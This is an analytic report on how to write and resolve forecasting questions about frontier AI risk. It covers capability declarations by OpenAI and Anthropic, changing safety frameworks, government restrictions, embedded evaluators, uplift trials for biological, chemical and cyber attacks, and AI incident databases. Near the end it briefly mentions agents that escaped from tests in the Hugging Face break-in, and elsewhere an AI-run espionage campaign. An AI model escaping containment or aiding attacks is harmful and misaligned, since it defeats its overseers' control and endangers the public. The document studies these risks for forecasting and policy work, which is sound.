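| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | It could not rule out the capability |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | The model had the capability |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's future models | Automated research | It expected to see the required rate of progress |

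ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", was a set of safeguards, so the company's announcement that it had activated ASL-3 was true whether or not Opus 4 could help anyone build a weapon. The biological ratings were based partly on uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model.

OpenAI's two announcements about Astra show how much wording can matter. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that the model met the Critical level. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it did. A question that asked whether OpenAI would "declare a Critical model" and closed on 31 August could reasonably resolve either way.

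OpenAI had stronger evidence for the September finding. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke into both using previously unknown flaws.

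An outside judge might still disagree with the rating. One route to Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered two. The other route requires a model to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single broad goal. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published. Question writers can avoid this dispute by resolving on OpenAI's declaration rather than on whether Astra has the capability.

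Anthropic's declaration in November is even easier to misread. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company wrote in an earlier version of its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 9 November, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

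The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected progress. But on the same evidence, "Will Anthropic declare that it has reached its AI research threshold in 2026?" would resolve yes, while "Will Anthropic find that one of its models has reached the threshold?" would not.

The simplest solution is to offer forecasters three answers: a positive finding, only a precautionary declaration, or neither. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a company will have a model with some dangerous capability by the deadline. If the company does have one, the forecaster expects a positive finding with 50% probability, only a precautionary declaration with 40%, and neither with 10%. If it doesn't, the forecaster puts the chance of a precautionary declaration at 30%.

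- Positive finding: 0.4 × 50% = 20%
- Precautionary declaration only: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 30% = 34%
- Neither: 46%

A forecaster should then give 54% to a question that counts any declaration and 20% to one that requires a positive finding. Both figures differ from the 40% chance of the capability itself. For declarations that a capability is *expected*, like Anthropic's, the question needs either a fourth answer or an explicit rule about which existing answer covers them.

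Whoever resolves the question should read the original announcement, because later summaries can omit that the developer applied the level as a precaution. OpenAI's September post called the February model the first it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity, but a month earlier the company had described its previous models simply as "assessed at" that level.

### Levels that disappear

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The company also cut the number of levels to two and moved nuclear and radiological risks into a list of research topics.

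This change affected AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which asked what levels OpenAI's models would reach in four categories from the old framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the end of the year OpenAI had treated a model as High in biology and chemistry, but none as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion, so any answer to that question would have been unfair to some forecasters. A "no", for example, would have rewarded those who expected the risk to stay low. Annulling the question would be the better choice. Resolving the weapons question also requires deciding whether a precautionary "High" counts and whether the new category, which covers only biology and chemistry, can be treated as the same as the old one.

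The old framework also scored each model separately before and after safeguards. Its first version, reproduced by AGORA, allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it calls its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Under the current framework, that rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and most users get a more restricted version. An old question about whether OpenAI would "deploy a Critical model" would have to specify whether "Critical" referred to the score before or after safeguards.

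Anthropic's levels have changed even more. On 10 February 2026 the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion in its February risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate.

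On 24 February, two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version dropped the threshold for entry-level research, kept the much higher one about doubling the rate of progress, and no longer matched each threshold to an AI Safety Level. Any question written in 2025 about when Anthropic would declare ASL-4 now referred to a level the company no longer planned to use.

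The rewrite also changed what would happen if Anthropic reached a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. A 2025 forecast that Anthropic would pause on reaching a threshold therefore depended partly on a commitment that Anthropic has since dropped.

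Questions about pauses also need a clause about the cause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Its August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributed the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, but the September post mentioned only the incident. A question about a pause "triggered by a capability threshold" could resolve yes based on the August post and no based on the September one.

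As with laws, it helps to copy a level's definition into the question and date it, but the company may still stop using that level. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so a question that runs for a year will probably outlast at least one version. Question writers should therefore specify a replacement in case a level disappears, such as the nearest equivalent chosen by a named judge, and state that the question will be annulled if there isn't one.

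### Models the public never sees

A company can have a dangerous model for months without announcing it. According to *joanv's shortform*, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it told the public. On the same day, it replaced its policy and published its first risk report under the new one. joanv asked whether the report should have covered Mythos. A complete rewrite of a policy takes a long time to prepare, so the shared date alone is poor evidence that either the internal release or the policy change caused the other.

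People also disagree about when a partly released model counts as public. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, its policy requires a discussion of how that model changes its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline for this. The dispute depends partly on whether giving Mythos to selected partners was a public deployment. A forecasting question about the first "released" model at a given level would raise the same issue.

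Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was already about a month old when it was published. For a question about what companies *have*, the deadline for evidence should be at least several months after the deadline for the capability.

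Companies also have reasons to declare early or late. Declaring early can make a model sound impressive, and it protects the company from accusations that it hid a danger. A company that issues a prospectus also has a legal reason, because investors can sue over risks it failed to disclose. But a declaration can also delay work and raise computing costs. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it paused the work that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. A company that expects these effects might choose harder tests or wait for more evidence.

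Forecasters can't easily tell which incentive is stronger, and the answer may change when a company is about to raise money or launch a product. This is a reason to treat a prediction of the declaration date as a forecast about the company as well as the model.

### Restrictions by governments

A government can also trigger resolution by publishing a finding about a model or by restricting the model. Questions that rely on findings need the same distinction between "has the capability" and "might have it". For restrictions, the government's level of certainty usually matters less than exactly what it restricted.

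LEAP's question on this counts only restrictions on a system's first public release. The median expert put the chance of one at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that models were already dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

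The US directive of 12 June 2026 fits the second argument well. It used export-control powers to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their release, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count it. If the question had asked about restricting *access* to a system, it would probably have resolved yes about four years before the date by which the median expert gave it a 50% chance of doing so. Someone could still have objected that the directive didn't restrict Americans' access, or that an export control protects national security rather than safety.

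The word "public" is also somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic describes the two models as configurations of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners. A literal reader could say that Mythos 5 never had a public release, so the directive might have delayed one. The institute's ruling still seems right, because the government cut off existing users and did not forbid a launch.

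LEAP's criterion could exclude European action too. Some forecasters expected the EU to act first under Article 93 of its AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can only withdraw or recall a model it has already released, so two of the three measures would fail the criterion for the same reason as the directive.

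A broader question could count any binding government order that prohibits a company from offering a model for at least 30 days. Separate questions could cover whether the order came before the model's release and whether it applied to everyone or only to foreigners. Private requests would remain a problem, because if officials asked a company to delay a launch and it agreed, the public might see only another voluntary decision.

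### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's private evidence could settle some of these questions without relying on the company's judgement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

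An earlier METR review shows that a reviewer with this kind of access can reach a different conclusion from the developer. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August that it had not reached its research threshold, although it was "less confident" than before. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

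A policymaker can use a judgement of "plausible", but a question that requires "more likely than not" can't resolve on it, because the word could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance. The review also came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. A question with a deadline at the end of August would already have resolved no by then, unless its writer had allowed extra time for evidence.

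Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluator can disclose them. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the missing material. Limits on what an evaluator may assess are a larger problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, and an evaluator inside a company might have no mandate to judge a particular threshold. A forecaster could then infer nothing about the capability from the evaluator's silence.

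Embedded evaluators are probably most useful as a second resolution source. The company's declaration would settle a question about what the company announces. For a question about whether a model has the capability, the writer could ask an evaluator, before the question opens, to publish the probability that it does by a fixed date. The question would resolve yes if that probability is above 50%. If the evaluator can't agree to this, the writer needs another judge or a test with a public score.

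## Questions about AI help to biological, chemical and cyber attackers

Uplift is how much access to AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In the uplift studies behind some companies' declarations about biological weapons, the group without AI can normally use the internet, because the fair comparison, Anthropic argues, is with the most accessible alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates or even whether AI helped.

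### Ratios and differences

Uplift can be measured as a difference (the success rate with AI minus the rate without it) or a ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without it). On a question about whether AI "at least doubles" attackers' success, a rise from 1% to 2% would count but one from 60% to 90% would not. If the question instead required a rise of five percentage points, only the second would count.

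Neither number measures how many more people could do harm, because that also depends on the size of the group. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, estimates how many people could make a virus in a laboratory now and how many could if AI coached them.

| Group | People | Able now | Able with AI | Ratio | Difference | Additional people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
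| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 30,000 |
| People with science or engineering degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 million |

The difference is largest for the biologists, although they add the fewest people. For the last group, a difference of less than one percentage point adds 1.8 million people. The ratio is a better measure here, but a ratio of 10 would look just as alarming in a group of a hundred people.

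### Three ways to ask

- **About an attack.** Will a biological attack kill at least 50 people by 2035, with substantial help from AI? Somebody has to carry out the attack, and investigators then have to find the attackers' chats and work out what they could have done without them.
- **About a controlled trial.** Will a randomised trial find that AI raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points? Nobody has to get hurt, but somebody has to run the trial.
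- **About an outcome, given a test result.** What is the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI matches leading virologists on a test? This connects a capability to a harm, but the connection is the forecasters' own judgement.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The best-known forecasts are of the last kind. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could, in early 2026, match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

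Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this test score until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Conditions based on test scores are often met early, since Epoch AI found that AI systems quickly approach perfect scores on most published biorisk tests.

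An expert who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% under the condition can't have given the condition more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Asked to imagine something they thought so unlikely, they may have pictured a world in which AI was far ahead of their expectations in every way, and forecast the risk in that world. The experts' forecast now may therefore differ from 1.5%.

Another result from the study supports this reading. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, slightly lower than for the test score. Yet being able to make a virus is much closer to being able to cause an epidemic than being able to answer questions about experiments is. Either the experts took the test score as a sign of other abilities, or the differences between scenarios are mostly noise.

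The same experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In this scenario the leading models' weights also stayed private, which matters because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

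*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3 had met the condition, so if the first panel's conditional forecast had been a good guide, the median should have been about 1.5%. It was 0.3% again, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. This is an imperfect test, because the second panel was a different group of people and the middle half of their answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

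Righetti's forecast covers only epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. He put the annual risk at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, rising to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI passed two thresholds. AI would pass the first if, in a trial, it enabled an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise influenza. It would pass the second if it helped people write attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Part of Righetti's increase comes from assuming that people without biology PhDs would become twice as likely to attempt an attack, which no trial of laboratory skill could confirm.

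### Twenty years without an epidemic

Waiting to see who is right would take a very long time. Suppose one forecaster thinks the annual risk is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. Their probabilities of 20 years without an epidemic are

0.997²⁰ ≈ 94% and 0.985²⁰ ≈ 74%.

The likelihood ratio is 94/74, or about 1.3, so someone who first thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should end up only 56% confident in the lower figure. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 190 years. The true risk would also change during that time as AI and its safeguards changed, so there would be even less evidence about any one level of capability.

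One epidemic in those 20 years would be more informative, because it is about four times as likely at 1.5% as at 0.3%. But people would first have to agree that humans caused it, and scientists were still arguing about the origin of Covid-19 five years after it appeared.

### Novices in the laboratory

A trial can produce evidence in months. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models whose safety filters were off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus.

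Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7. The 10-point rise in Righetti's first threshold therefore looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, although these tasks were simpler than synthesising influenza. So by the summer of 2025, AI had met the test-score condition but apparently not the trial condition.

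This doesn't mean that AI was useless. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. (Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.)

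Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected more, with median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 65 forecasters answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

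One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practising. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and chats and found another explanation, which is that the AI gave some of them bad advice. In one task, the original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had finished, so the rest seemed to lack hands-on skill. The rereading showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and that the AI had often misadvised the others. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

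The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A lack of practice would hold novices back whichever model they used, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise warns against relying on inexperience for security. The 41% may overstate the novices' skill, though, since those who chose the right materials were probably also more careful in the lab.

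Parry and colleagues also asked about repeats of the trial. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. A question about a repeat could read:

> The question concerns the first randomised trial published in 2027 or 2028 that repeats the core tasks of the 2025 trial with at least 200 novices in each group and an AI model released in the previous 18 months. It resolves yes if the success rate is at least 10 percentage points higher with AI than with the internet alone, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. If nobody publishes such a trial, the question closes without an answer.

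With 200 people in each group, a trial would detect a rise from 7% to 17% almost nine times in ten. A trial as small as the first would detect it only about half the time, so a "no" would be weak evidence against a rise that large. The question limits the model's age because trials are slow. Companies launched four new frontier models while the first trial was running (METR, 2026). That trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year, so the question may well close without an answer.

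METR also warns that such trials measure the participants' skill with AI as well as the AI. In this one, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. A determined attacker with a year to practise might get much more out of the same model.

### Trials on paper and on computers

Most other trials end with a written plan or a computer task. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), covers the early trials. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant effect.

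Later trials have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did computer-based tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A question about whether AI "provides uplift to novices in biology" could resolve yes based on one trial and no based on the other.

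In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. None of the six other developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) had reported such a trial. Anthropic gave the result as the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. If the group without AI scores 50%, this ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the AI is. A threshold set as a ratio could therefore become impossible to reach as people using the internet without AI write better plans.

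*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by Amazon, whose researchers fixed the rules in advance. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. "Material" uplift required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the standard when retested, so the writer of a question about this model would have to specify the version.

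Anthropic's 2026 trials involve tasks closer to experts' work, but they are very small. Participants using Mythos Preview wrote virology protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

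In a separate exercise on protecting crops, two of three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But a random ranking would put general biologists in the top two places one time in five. All six teams had AI, so the exercise didn't measure uplift in the usual sense of how much better people do with AI than without it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a later model, has asked the company to scale up its human trials.

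| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Questions about biological threats | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Acquisition plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Computer-based biology | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
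| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Attack plans in four domains | Material uplift only for radiological plans |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 15, in five teams | Catastrophic scenarios | Moderate to high uplift, by the teams' own account |

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that a large change in the number reported would show up within a year. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and by the Poisson rule used earlier for deaths, chance alone would rarely move the yearly count by more than about 120.

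It is harder to find out whether the attackers used AI. Victims see the damage, but usually only the company that runs the model can see what the attackers asked it to do, and that company decides what to publish. The public learned of an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 because Anthropic reported it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases of biological research with Claude that also became public through the company's own report.

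Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with AI's help in a year and use commercial services for 600 of them. If the providers detect half of those 600 and publish a third of what they detect, the public learns of 100 attacks. If the providers detect all 600 the next year, the published count doubles to 200, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. The other 400 attacks are never counted, because the criminals ran downloaded models on their own computers, where no provider could detect the misuse.

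The answer to a question that counts published cases depends partly on how well companies look for cases and how many they disclose. LEAP avoids this problem by forecasting total losses under slow and rapid AI progress, but total losses reflect AI's net effect on attack and defense. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, losses could stay flat even if it helps attackers enormously.

Trials are easier to run for hacking than for biology, because participants can carry out a complete attack on a practice network. The network has to be properly sealed, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Uplift becomes a less useful measure once an agent can carry out the whole attack by itself, because the human contributes little beyond the request. The cost of a successful attack, or the time it takes, would then be more informative than the success rate of people with AI.

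Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that companies' scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, come from different tasks. A forecasting question about which company has the highest score would therefore not compare them on the same test.

### Chemical weapons

There is least evidence about chemical weapons. None of the epidemic forecasts covers them, and companies often combine them with biological weapons in a single rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats three models as High in "Biological and Chemical risk", so a question that resolved on this rating wouldn't show which danger had increased. The epidemic studies' threshold of 100,000 deaths would also be far too high for chemical attacks, because chemicals don't spread from person to person.

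In Amazon's trial, 137 people wrote chemical plans. Graders judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with AI contained expert-level instruction, compared with 19% of the biological plans, but neither group showed material uplift. Expert-level help adds little if people can write equally good plans with a search engine. The chemical plans came closest to the standard for material uplift on operational matters, when people used AI to revise an existing plan.

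The specialists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic were more worried. They rated its help with chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating for biology. People without the relevant expertise got moderate uplift. The specialists also found arithmetic errors and plans that would still have needed trained chemists. The two companies tested different models with different methods, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's model was more dangerous or was just rated more generously.

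For now, the best way to write a question about chemical uplift is to use Amazon's rules, under which graders don't know which plans used AI and the minimum improvement is fixed in advance. The question would still be only about plans, because researchers can't responsibly test whether the plans would work.

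## Incident databases, news and official reports as evidence

Unlike a controlled trial, which produces its own evidence, a question about real-world harm has to rely on records that others keep, usually incident databases, news stories, or reports that companies file with a government. Nobody designed these records to settle forecasts, and they don't share a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

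### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other document to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Submissions join a review queue, and a human editor checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the document to the existing incident as another report. If not, the editor writes a new record with its own number, called an incident ID.

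*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the event would have happened without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

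The word "alleged" matters to forecasters because the editors record what their sources claim and don't investigate every claim themselves. An entry that mentions 60 deaths shows only that somebody has publicly linked an AI to 60 deaths.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses AI models to sort news stories for its incident monitor. The monitor takes clusters of stories about AI from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models label each cluster an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or unrelated. They also label the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model compares the event with similar ones already listed to determine whether to merge them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system processes events that are one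 to four days old.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read AIID's reports and classify each incident by risk, cause and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600. The tracker doesn't collect incidents of its own, so a question that requires confirmation from both AIID and the tracker has only one source.

AIAAIC, which began in June 2019 as a private project, has a wider scope. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. A scandal over a simple formula for predicting exam grades could qualify, even with no AI involved and nobody injured.

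| Collection | What counts | Who decides | What one entry covers | Delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Human editors | An event or a linked series | No fixed limit | About 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm (incidents) or plausible harm (hazards) | Language models | A cluster of news stories | One to four days | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in December 2026 |
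| MIT tracker | Whatever AIID includes | AIID's editors, then a language model | An AIID incident | Longer than AIID's | The same 1,600 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms or automation | Reviewers | An incident or controversy | Depends on the review | – |

The OECD's total is about twelve times AIID's, partly because the OECD includes many things that AIID would leave out. Of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in early December 2026, eight were incidents and 12 were hazards. The hazards included warnings about AI from the head of MI6 and from Bill Gates, and two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

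The eight incidents were hardly comparable. One involved a South Korean student who cheated in exams, and another covered AI-enabled fraud throughout Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped a romance scam before the victim lost any money. The monitor labelled this an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

### What a rising count measures

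AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024, which Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) describes as an increase of 56.4%, implying 149 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, a further 55% rise. It also reports that the OECD's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. AIID's growth has probably continued. Atherton's count of additions between May and July 2026 is equivalent to almost 600 a year, although some may be older events.

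TIME reported that researchers are borrowing methods from disease surveillance to interpret such figures. Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because confirmed cases of a disease can rise just because more people take a test. For AI, the count is roughly a product of four factors:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share that the press reports × share of those that editors enter

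If AI use and the share of incidents reported in the press each rose by 25%, the number of recorded incidents would rise by 56% (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56). That would match the increase in either year, even though AI had become no more dangerous per use and total harm had risen by only 25%.

The evidence on the separate factors is all weak. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that much of the rise comes from greater interest in AI. But AI news also includes stories about stock prices and new products, and if those stories multiply, the incident share falls even if harm is growing.

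A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey doesn't rely on press reports. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's count rose by more than half. Among organisations that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that harm did increase, but mostly at organisations that already had problems. The survey leaves out China and can't measure harm to people outside the organisations, such as scam victims.

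Scams account for much of the change in AIID's contents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The proportion caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell, but the number of such incidents may still have risen, because the total grew from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If the proportion had fallen from 30% to 25%, for example, the number would have risen from 70 to about 90.

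Journalists also shift their attention between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted stories into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A question about the number of recorded cyberattacks by AI could therefore resolve yes because journalists had switched from covering deepfakes to covering cyberattacks, even if the attacks had not become more frequent.

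A change in editing rules can suddenly change an incident count. The AI Incident Database found some of its early entries by searching the first three pages of Google results, so its low counts for early years partly reflect how people searched. Version 2 of its editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, makes explicit that a scam campaign and one notable case within it can each have an incident ID. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier events. If counts from before and after either date differ, the new rules may be part of the reason.

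### Missing cases, duplicates and disagreements

In AIID's guide, Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the database as a census. They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harm inside private organisations. They add that a lack of records for a country is not evidence that it had no incidents. The OECD's pipeline handles many languages, which helps with the bias towards English but not with events that no newspaper covered.

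Duplicates are a bigger problem in the OECD's monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, according to its methodology. Lawsuits, investigations and fines nearly always come after those four days. For example, one of the December entries is about the European Commission preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, though the Hugging Face break-in already had an entry from July. AIID's editors would normally attach such an investigation to the original incident.

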